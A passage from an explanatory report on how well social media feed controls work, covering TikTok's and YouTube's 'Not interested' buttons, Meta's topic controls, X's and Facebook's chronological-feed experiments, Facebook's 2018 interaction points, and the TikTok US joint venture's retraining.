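Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", although "Not interested" removed more of each topic in the experiment. This may be because it is easier to see whether a channel has disappeared than whether a topic has, since topics have no clear boundaries. Users may also often want to remove a particular channel, in which case the channel button is the better choice. The channel button also did best in Mozilla's experiment with YouTube volunteers.

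### Steering or a lasting instruction

The relapses suggest that pressing "Not interested" on TikTok influences the feed but doesn't permanently block a topic. Suppose a system adds 1 point to its estimate of a user's interest in cooking for every cooking video watched and subtracts 5 for every press of the button. After 40 videos and 10 presses, the estimate is −10. If the user then watches another 30 cooking videos, it rises to +20, even though the user never took back any of the presses.

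TikTok's actual calculation is certainly more complicated, and the experiment can't show whether later viewing outweighs the button presses or their influence fades over time. In either case, the presses serve as evidence of the user's tastes, and the system can revise its estimate when new evidence arrives. A lasting instruction, such as a filter that removed every video it recognised as being about cooking, would keep those videos out of the feed even if the user watched more cooking videos elsewhere.

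A relapse isn't obviously a fault. Someone who gets tired of recipes in March and takes up baking in June would probably want the recipes back. Someone who has given up betting but watches a few betting videos in a weak moment would probably want the feed to keep leaving such videos out. Both users send the same signals, so the system can't tell them apart from their viewing alone. It could ask them, or offer separate controls for "less of this for now" and "never show me this".

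Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, was more critical in the interview with Northeastern Global News, arguing that a button that doesn't work as labeled is a "dark pattern", or manipulative design, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. But the button did reduce how often the topics appeared, and in ten of the fifteen runs the researchers detected no relapse. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether users can reasonably take "Not interested" to be a permanent request.

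TikTok also lets users filter out keywords and refresh their feeds, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test these controls. The refresh feature is now part of a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. As Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, the state alleges that TikTok told users the feature would reset their recommendations, when it changed them only temporarily. The state also alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users a version that did nothing, to compare them with users who had the working one. TikTok has broadly denied the allegations.

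### What the scripts leave out

The simulated TikTok accounts had only one interest, so the experiment can't show how much wanted content a user might lose by pressing "Not interested". Real users usually have several interests, and these can overlap. For example, someone who dislikes diet videos may enjoy running videos, and pressing "Not interested" on the diet videos could also reduce the number of running videos they see.

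Real users are also inconsistent. They may press the button on one fitness video, watch the next and skip the third. The scripted accounts signalled disinterest in every video they identified as on topic throughout the second phase. Mixed signals would probably make the button less effective, and the relapses show that a complete change of behaviour can undo its effect, but the study didn't test inconsistent behaviour.

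Developing new interests would probably help a user clear an unwanted topic from the feed. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts skipped everything outside the unwanted topic, so they gave TikTok no evidence of what to recommend instead. A real user might come across gardening videos, start watching them and push cooking out of the feed more quickly. The closest test of this is the YouTube strategy of watching neutral news, which reduced the unwanted topic by an average of 38%. No account in either study combined the button with watching something new, although many users would do both.

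The scripts also can't control which version of the platform an account gets. In a court filing quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed that its tests may leave some traffic on the original version while other users get a new feature. If two clones landed in different test groups, their feeds could differ for reasons unrelated to their scripts. Repeating the experiment makes test groups a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but they could still explain some of the differences between runs. Even a pattern found in every run may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the platform's behaviour had changed significantly within three years of earlier audits.

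## Studies with real users: controls, written instructions and switching the algorithm off

YouTube's "Not interested" button cut the unwanted topic by 88% on the homepages of simulated accounts, where software pressed it on every unwanted video. Real users are less consistent, and in a large field experiment the button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

Platforms have since added controls that accept lists of topics and requests in plain language, but they have said little about how long a request continues to affect recommendations once the user's behaviour contradicts it. Some platforms also let users switch to a feed without personalised ranking. An experiment on X suggests that switching does not remove all of the algorithm's influence, because people keep following the accounts they found through it.

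### Mozilla's experiment with YouTube volunteers

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and recommendation on YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups that determined what the button did. In four groups, it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, it sent nothing to YouTube and only recorded that the person had rejected the video.

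Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, explains how the researchers counted failures. They paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two were too similar, the pair counted as a "bad recommendation". One volunteer, for example, rejected a video about twist endings in horror films and then got one from the same channel about frightening opening scenes. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a model on those judgements to assess the rest.

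Compared with the control group, the four signals prevented these shares of bad recommendations:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The pairs the assistants saw were chosen partly using an early version of the model, so they aren't typical of all recommendations. The model estimated that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. If the same proportional reductions held across all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would cut bad pairs from 23 per 1,000 to about 13, and "Not interested" would cut them to about 20.

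Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, and people said the controls didn't change their recommendations at all, even though the experiment found that each one had some effect. This may be because hardly anyone would notice a change from 23 to 20. Many participants described trial and error, and Mozilla reports that people felt they had to log out, open new accounts or use privacy tools to manage their recommendations. The participants had signed up for a project called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less satisfied with YouTube than its users in general.

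### Why the buttons did so much worse than in the simulations

The simulated accounts of Liu and colleagues pressed "Not interested" repeatedly on a single topic, whereas a volunteer might press it once on a video about a war and watch news about the same war that evening. Mozilla measured whether later videos resembled a particular rejected one, which is narrower than Liu and colleagues' measure of how much of the homepage a topic filled. Volunteers in every group could presumably still use YouTube's own buttons, which would have made the groups more alike and all four signals look weaker.

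The most effective button also differed, with "Don't recommend channel" working better than "Not interested" among the volunteers, even when Mozilla counted only recommendations from other channels. Much of this is probably due to how little a single press of "Not interested" reveals. "Don't recommend channel" identifies the channel exactly, but one "Not interested" could be about the topic, the presenter or the length of the video. After 40 presses on videos that have only their topic in common, the topic is the obvious explanation.

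The channel button didn't completely block recommendations from a rejected video's channel. These made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group, and the button reduced this to about 0.1%. Some of the remaining recommendations appeared within a week of a volunteer pressing the button. Volunteers may have returned to the channel through a search, though Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

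YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics. That is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure, since someone who rejects one horror video may be happy to watch others, but it doesn't explain why people kept getting videos from a channel they had asked not to see.

The TikTok cloning study couldn't test whether a signal wears off by itself. In Mozilla's data, the controls' effect did not differ significantly between recommendations made within a week of the signal, within four weeks and later. But the effects were small to begin with, so the comparison could easily have missed some fading. Bad recommendations also became rarer over time in general, so some of what users reject may disappear even if they do nothing.

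The position of the feedback button made a large difference to how often people gave feedback. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for a separate group who had only YouTube's own menus. That difference was not statistically significant because a few very active people made the data too noisy. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The extra button did not measurably reduce how much people watched.

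### Topic lists, written requests and resets

The newer controls let users state an interest directly, so they no longer have to wait for an unwanted video and react to it. Meta, which owns Instagram, Threads and Facebook, has introduced several:

- Instagram started testing "Your Algorithm" in October 2025 and then opened it to all US users of Reels, its short-video feed, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. A panel lists the interests that the system has inferred, with sample videos, and users can add or remove topics. It reached the main feed in June 2026.
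- Threads introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026 and "Your Algo" in June, as Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) reports. With "Dear Algo", a user writes a public post asking for more or less of something.
- Facebook started accepting requests in plain language in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, describes a chatbot prompt that works alongside a list of topics. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post.

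The follow-up question could fix a weakness of the old button, since it lets the user explain that the problem is the presenter and not the topic. Instagram's controls let users say which subjects they like, but Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

Instagram has also looked for ways to make its panel easier to find, such as letting users open it by dragging down the home screen. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, warning that some of these ideas "might not work". Mozilla's experience with its one-click button suggests that easier access could increase use considerably.

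Some controls limit scrolling time but don't change what the feed selects. Meta's *User Control* lists a reminder that appears after a chosen amount of time each day and a sleep mode that silences notifications.

### When a request and later behaviour conflict

Suppose someone removes dieting from their list of interests, and then watches three diet videos. In Trattner (2026), *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, a researcher of news recommender systems asks what should happen next. The companies have given partial answers:

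| Control | What the company has said about its effect |
|---|---|
| Facebook's written requests | Recommendations can change within the same session, but the system combines requests with its existing signals |
| Topics added on Facebook | The topic gets extra weight for a limited period |
| Threads' "Dear Algo" | The request lasts three days |
| TikTok's topic controls | They do not remove a subject entirely |
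| Instagram's reset | Recommendations become personalised again through later interactions |

These answers leave unclear whether a user's request or other signals take priority when they conflict. If Facebook combines them, watching three diet videos might be enough to outweigh a request, or it might take thirty. The limit on "Dear Algo" is at least clear, as a request lasts three days. That suits the examples from Meta that PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports, such as seeing more posts during a live basketball game, but it would be of little use to someone trying to stop gambling.

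*Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports from Meta's engineering blog that new topics get extra weight. This probably helps because somebody who has just taken up gardening has no history of watching gardening videos, so a system that relied on behaviour alone would rarely show them any. When they request the topic, a temporary boost puts some in the feed. If they watch the videos, the topic will probably stay after the boost ends, and if they skip them it will probably fade.

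This would also make the control look better in a short test than in a long one. A researcher who added a topic and checked the feed the next day would be measuring the boost. The researcher would have to wait until the boost ended to measure any lasting effect, and Hutchinson's article doesn't give the boost's duration.

Trattner argues that platforms should distinguish between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it deliberately. Someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks because a friend might have it doesn't necessarily want to keep reading about it after the friend gets good news. He proposes that users should be able to ask to see a topic less often, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice, and that a pause should last the full period whatever the user reads in the meantime. A softer "show less" request could still adapt to behaviour if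 the platform explained this.

The case against permanent exclusions is that people change their minds and forget their settings, and that software misclassifies videos. Trattner's proposal deals with the first problem by giving each request a duration. Misclassification is harder to deal with, because a filter for dieting might also remove videos about diabetes, and the user would have no way of knowing what was missing. Trattner suggests that the interface show how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

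A reset clears the profile, and the system then starts learning again, so an interest the user has just removed can return the same way it first arrived. Instagram lets users review and unfollow accounts when they reset, but doesn't require them to. TikTok's equivalent is its refresh feature, which New York's attorney general alleges had only a temporary effect.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, as Trattner summarises them, recommend that resets be complete and permanent, and that feedback controls have swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether a platform is meeting its legal duty to protect minors.

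### How little outsiders have tested

Most public information about the newer controls comes from the companies that run them, and there is little independent evidence on whether the controls work. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the controls on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy published the review with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and the Annenberg School for Communication describes it in *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026).

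Moy compared the platforms' features and identified nine common types of control. Most platforms offered some way to intervene directly in personalisation, but the options varied widely and were quite limited. Moy did not study a sample of teenagers, so the review can't show how many of them use the controls or whether their feeds change. Moy also concluded that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content and how the tools alter feeds. Labelling matters because removing a topic can only affect videos the platform has recognised as being about it.

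Trattner calls for tests that run over time. One would check whether an excluded topic returned before the agreed date, and another whether "show less" reduced a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The cloning method from the TikTok study would suit both. Researchers could give several accounts the same history, submit a written request from half of them, and then play a few videos on the unwanted topic on every account each day for a month. If the feeds of the two halves became indistinguishable, the request would no longer be having an effect.

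### A feed without profiling

Users who don't trust any of these controls may prefer to turn off personalised ranking. As Trattner summarises it, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large to offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and, where they offer several ways of ordering items, to make the choice directly accessible. Neither article gives users a general right to a full reset.

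A feed without profiling still has to order its items. It could show posts from followed accounts, newest first, or show everybody the most popular posts. Article 38 also gives users an option without changing the default, so people who never open their settings will keep the personalised feed. Australia has also proposed an opt-out. *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Mosseri opposes parts of it.

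### What happened when people on X switched

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed affects people's political views. They recruited active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. At the time, X offered an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

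The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among people who started on the algorithmic feed. The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from those who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
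| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The sizes are uncertain. For views of Zelensky, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 13 points. But a combined index of all the political questions also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, so it is unlikely that the researchers happened to pick the questions that changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

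The half of the experiment that tested switching the algorithm off was about three times as large as the other half, so a small sample can't explain the lack of effect. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it for an unspecified time before the study began. The experiment therefore shows that seven weeks without the algorithm left their views much the same as those of people who kept it. It doesn't directly show that the changes in the group that had it switched on would have lasted.

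### Why switching off changed so little

The most likely explanation lies in the accounts that people follow. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed. They found that the algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but people who switched away from it mostly kept following the accounts they already had.

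A chronological feed draws on those accounts, so the algorithm can still shape it after the user has turned the algorithm off. The researchers checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. Some people who started on the chronological feed had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. If they had switched back, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their feed would have been 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The estimate is rough (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 participants across the whole study ran the extension at that stage.

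This could also explain why Facebook's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed found no political effects. Its participants had used the ranked feed beforehand, so they may already have been following accounts they found through it.

The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might still differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. An experiment that switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people would deal with this problem.

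The results describe X in 2023 and may not apply elsewhere, and the company could have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing. The political effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. About 85% of participants reported mostly or always using their assigned feed, so the average effects are probably a little smaller than they would have been with full compliance.

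If the explanation is right, someone who wants to undo the algorithm's influence on X has to review the accounts they follow as well as change the setting. A non-profiling option under Article 38 would have the same weakness wherever it shows posts from followed accounts. A feed of generally popular posts would avoid this, but people would also lose the accounts they had chosen for themselves.

### Reordering a feed in the browser

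Users and researchers can also change a feed after it has left the operator's servers. A browser extension reads the posts the platform has sent, scores them by its own rules and reorders them before they appear on the screen. The operator's code and model stay the same.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used this method on X in an experiment published in *Science*. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, their extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants feel warmer towards the opposing party, and seeing more made them feel colder, in both cases by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats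 and Republicans.

Two points is a small change for an individual, but ten days is a short time. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on the same kind of feeling when people switched between X's two feeds for seven weeks. The two results are compatible because the extension targeted hostile posts, while switching feeds changed the whole mixture of politics, news and entertainment. We therefore can't tell what a differently designed algorithm could do from the fact that X's had no measurable effect on hostility in 2023.

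The method lets outside researchers decide what to change and assign the change at random without the operator's permission. But an extension that works in a desktop browser can't rearrange the feed in a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling. It can reorder or hide posts that the platform has sent, but can't restore those the platform removed earlier. A website redesign can also break the extension.

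Reordering also affects the recommender indirectly. If an extension moves a hostile post from third place to fortieth, the user will probably never reach it and so won't like, reply to or pause over it. The platform then learns from a history that the extension has shaped, and may send fewer such posts. In a long experiment, it would be hard to separate the effect of the new order from the platform's response to it.

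Bluesky is a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, so nobody needs to work around the operator. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed that shows users how it works and lets them change it. Researchers at Princeton have built a tool that lets people create a feed from scratch. One of them, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, told Schwarz that they wanted to see how people cope with the "messiness" of having that much control (*What happens when social media users take back control?*, 2026). Many people may not want to do the work. Trattner argues that controls in general can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

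## Evidence from operators changing their own systems

Operators can change everyone's feed at once, including the feeds of people who never open their settings. They regularly retrain their models and adjust ranking weights, and some add temporary rules around elections. They can usually predict fairly well how a change will affect the metrics they test beforehand, such as clicks and time spent, but they have been much worse at predicting how publishers and political parties will respond.

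### Retraining by the minute

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, describes a recommender system that keeps learning while it serves users. When the system recommends an item, it records the information it used to make the prediction. When the user responds, a program joins the response to that record to make a training example. Some responses, such as purchases, come days later, so the program keeps older unmatched records on disk. One copy of the model learns from the examples as they arrive and regularly sends its new parameters to the copy that produces recommendations.

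The models usually take up several terabytes, too much to resend every few minutes. Most of that space holds vectors for individual users, items and other features, and only a small fraction of these change each minute. The system therefore sends only the changed vectors, about once a minute. In the engineers' example, 100,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers come to about 400 megabytes. The neural network's shared parameters change more slowly, so the system sends them once a day, at a quiet hour. A feed at six in the evening may depend on vectors from a minute earlier and a network from the night before, so an auditor who asks which version of the model produced it may not get a simple answer.

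The engineers used a week of advertising data to simulate different update intervals. They measured how often the model scored a clicked advertisement higher than an unclicked one.

| Time between updates | With continuous training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the gain came from updating every hour instead of every five hours. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the engineers reported improvements of 14% to 18% on each of seven days. They don't explain why these improvements were so much larger than in the simulation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Some newer systems, such as those of Yandex Music and Disney+, update less often.

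The system can also lose some of what it has learned when a server fails, because the engineers back it up only once a day. They calculate that with 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users, one server failure every ten days would erase a day's updates for about 15,000 people. They found this acceptable because it hardly affects overall accuracy, but for a researcher following one account, it is another way the feed could change for no visible reason.

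Faster retraining doesn't break the feedback loop between recommendations and training data. If a model underestimates a user's interest in gardening and stops showing them gardening videos, the user has no chance to correct the estimate, however often the operator retrains the model. The operator can show some videos at random to find interests the model has missed, but many of those videos will be poor recommendations.

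### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from businesses and the media. Nieman Lab (2018) quotes the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that watching videos or reading news was too often "just a passive experience". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The company also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared users might eventually leave.

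Facebook created a measure called "meaningful social interactions" and ranked posts to produce as much of it as possible. Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

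Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies. A comment could count as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word comment would therefore earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value, whether it was an insult or a message of sympathy.

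Some of this was already in place. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new measure wasn't a "sea change", because the company had long used likes, comments and shares in ranking.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the point values. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also predicted how many more posts people would write, using experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The points thus reflected how much people valued comments in general, and applied equally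 to arguments under a news story.

### What happened after the launch

The change largely achieved what Facebook wanted. In the company's tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true, since the feed is only part of the platform.

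Other results were worse. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In India, the new measure reduced the number of people using the Android app each day. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it combined the measure with more video.

Publishers and politicians also adapted. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain, Taiwan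 and India made similar complaints.

These people had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may prefer to say that an algorithm made it do so. The link between negative comments and clicks also doesn't prove that the new points caused either. But the complaints came from both publishers and parties, in several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists took them seriously enough to warn of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. The change probably made angry posts more rewarding to publish, but its effect on politics outside Facebook is much less certain.

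Facebook had tested three strengths of the new measure on some users before the launch, but such tests were unlikely to reveal this problem. If a company tries new weights on 1% of users, a publisher's total audience barely changes, so the publisher has no reason to write angrier headlines until everyone gets the new weights. A test on a whole country would capture more of this adaptation, but the company would have few countries to compare and would have to wait for publishers to change their habits.

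Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any algorithm in some way and that the company had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. That is reasonable, but the employees had mainly warned about the kinds of posts Facebook was rewarding, and he didn't answer those warnings.

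Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and argued that some proposed fixes have worse trade-offs than the problems they address. Leaked memos are indeed a selection, and one employee's view isn't necessarily the company's. But Clegg was replying to a series of articles and didn't discuss the 2018 points.

Facebook took more than two and a half years to stop rewarding posts for "angry" reactions. When all reactions still had the same weight, one employee pointed out that people in Myanmar regard a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced that the value would fall to zero. Employees had also considered 0.5, and discussed with the communications team which number would be easier to defend publicly.

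### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

Facebook's later experiment with a chronological feed had a much stronger design, because it assigned the change at random. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

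Meta worked with the academics but could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the studies as rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the algorithm group (1.37 divided by 1.73 is 0.79). Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US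 Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%.

The content of the Facebook feed changed too:

| Type of content | Average share of feeds | Relative change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | −43% |

People saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content also increased, but by less, and uncivil content did not decrease. Polarisation, political knowledge and the other main attitudes the researchers measured did not change significantly.

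The chronological feed reduced one problem but worsened another. Untrustworthy content increased by a large proportion, but only from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%, which may help explain why attitudes didn't change. Three months may also have been too short for attitudes to shift, or participants may have kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, as people on X did.

The design had the same limitation as Facebook's tests in 2018. Participants' friends still had the algorithmic feed, which continued to influence what they posted and shared, and publishers still wrote for an audience that mostly used it. The experiment can therefore show the effect of giving a chronological feed to one person whose network still uses the algorithmic one, but not the effect of giving it to the whole country.

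### Emergency changes during the experiment

The usual algorithm, which the control group kept, changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed in that period. These "break-glass" measures were meant to reduce the spread of false claims about the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

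Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of views of news links on Facebook and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to 68.8% more in the chronological feed). The emergency changes could therefore account for a considerable part of the difference.

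For a rough estimate of the changes' effect, suppose they cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the entire experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 22% less such content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less (0.591 divided by 0.76 is 0.78). The correction should probably be smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, 40 days into the 90-day experiment. But election misinformation may have surged at the same time and hidden part of the changes' effect.

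The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, and Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. A comparison before and after an election also can't fully separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the news. The 24% figure is therefore good evidence that the feed changed, but how much the emergency measures contributed is uncertain.

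Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes some of the measures from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. One reduced the distribution of possible hate speech or incitement in proportion to the estimated probability that a post broke the rules, so a post rated 60% likely to break them would lose 60% of its distribution. Facebook stopped a similar measure against claims of voter fraud on 30 November and stopped this one in early December, then brought both back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The experiment's comparison group therefore probably had at least three versions of the feed, one before the measures, one while they were in place and one in the last weeks of December.

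Guess and colleagues accepted that the algorithm had changed but argued that this affected only how far the results apply to other periods. Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, reports that they replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook was using during the study. This is a good defence of the randomised comparison, which still measures the average difference between the feeds people actually had. It gives much less support to any general claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, and Guess and colleagues agree that readers shouldn't draw that conclusion.

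The disagreement has continued over how much Meta controlled the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control how researchers coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Readers had been warned that another ranking system might give different results, but they had no way of knowing that the system had changed during the study. A public, dated log of major ranking changes would have let them check whether it had.

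### TikTok's American algorithm

In January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a new majority American-owned company. ByteDance kept 19.9% of it, and the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. The joint venture announced that it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. It also took over US content moderation decisions.

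The announcement doesn't make clear whether retraining means training a model from scratch on only American data or continuing to train ByteDance's existing model on American data. In the second case, the model would keep much of what it had learned from users elsewhere. If TikTok's system works like Monolith, it was already learning continuously from American users, so the main change would be excluding everyone else's data.

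New parameters would also leave the old ranking weights in place unless the company changed those too. "Update" could include the weights, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

ByteDance still owns the underlying algorithm. *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) explains that an outright sale would have needed the Chinese government's approval, and cites a Bloomberg report that the joint venture may pay up to half its US profits as a licence fee. Oracle helps the joint venture review the source code. *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026) says Oracle can audit what the algorithm does, but can't change it alone or block updates from ByteDance's technology. Oracle is also an owner and hosts the system, so it is hardly an independent auditor. Many details of the arrangement aren't public.

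Within days, users accused the new company of suppressing TikTok posts critical of President Trump during protests in Minnesota. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed instances of this, and he ordered an investigation. The joint venture blamed a power outage at a data centre. An outage, a new moderation policy or a retrained model could each make a video disappear from people's feeds, so the complaints don't show that retraining was responsible.

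Neither Gordon nor Sifaoui reports measurements of the feed before and after the change. A good comparison would need recordings of American feeds from before January 2026, and feeds from other countries to identify changes that TikTok made everywhere. Even then, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of retraining from those of the change in moderation, because the same company took control of both at the same time.

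### Removing data from a trained model

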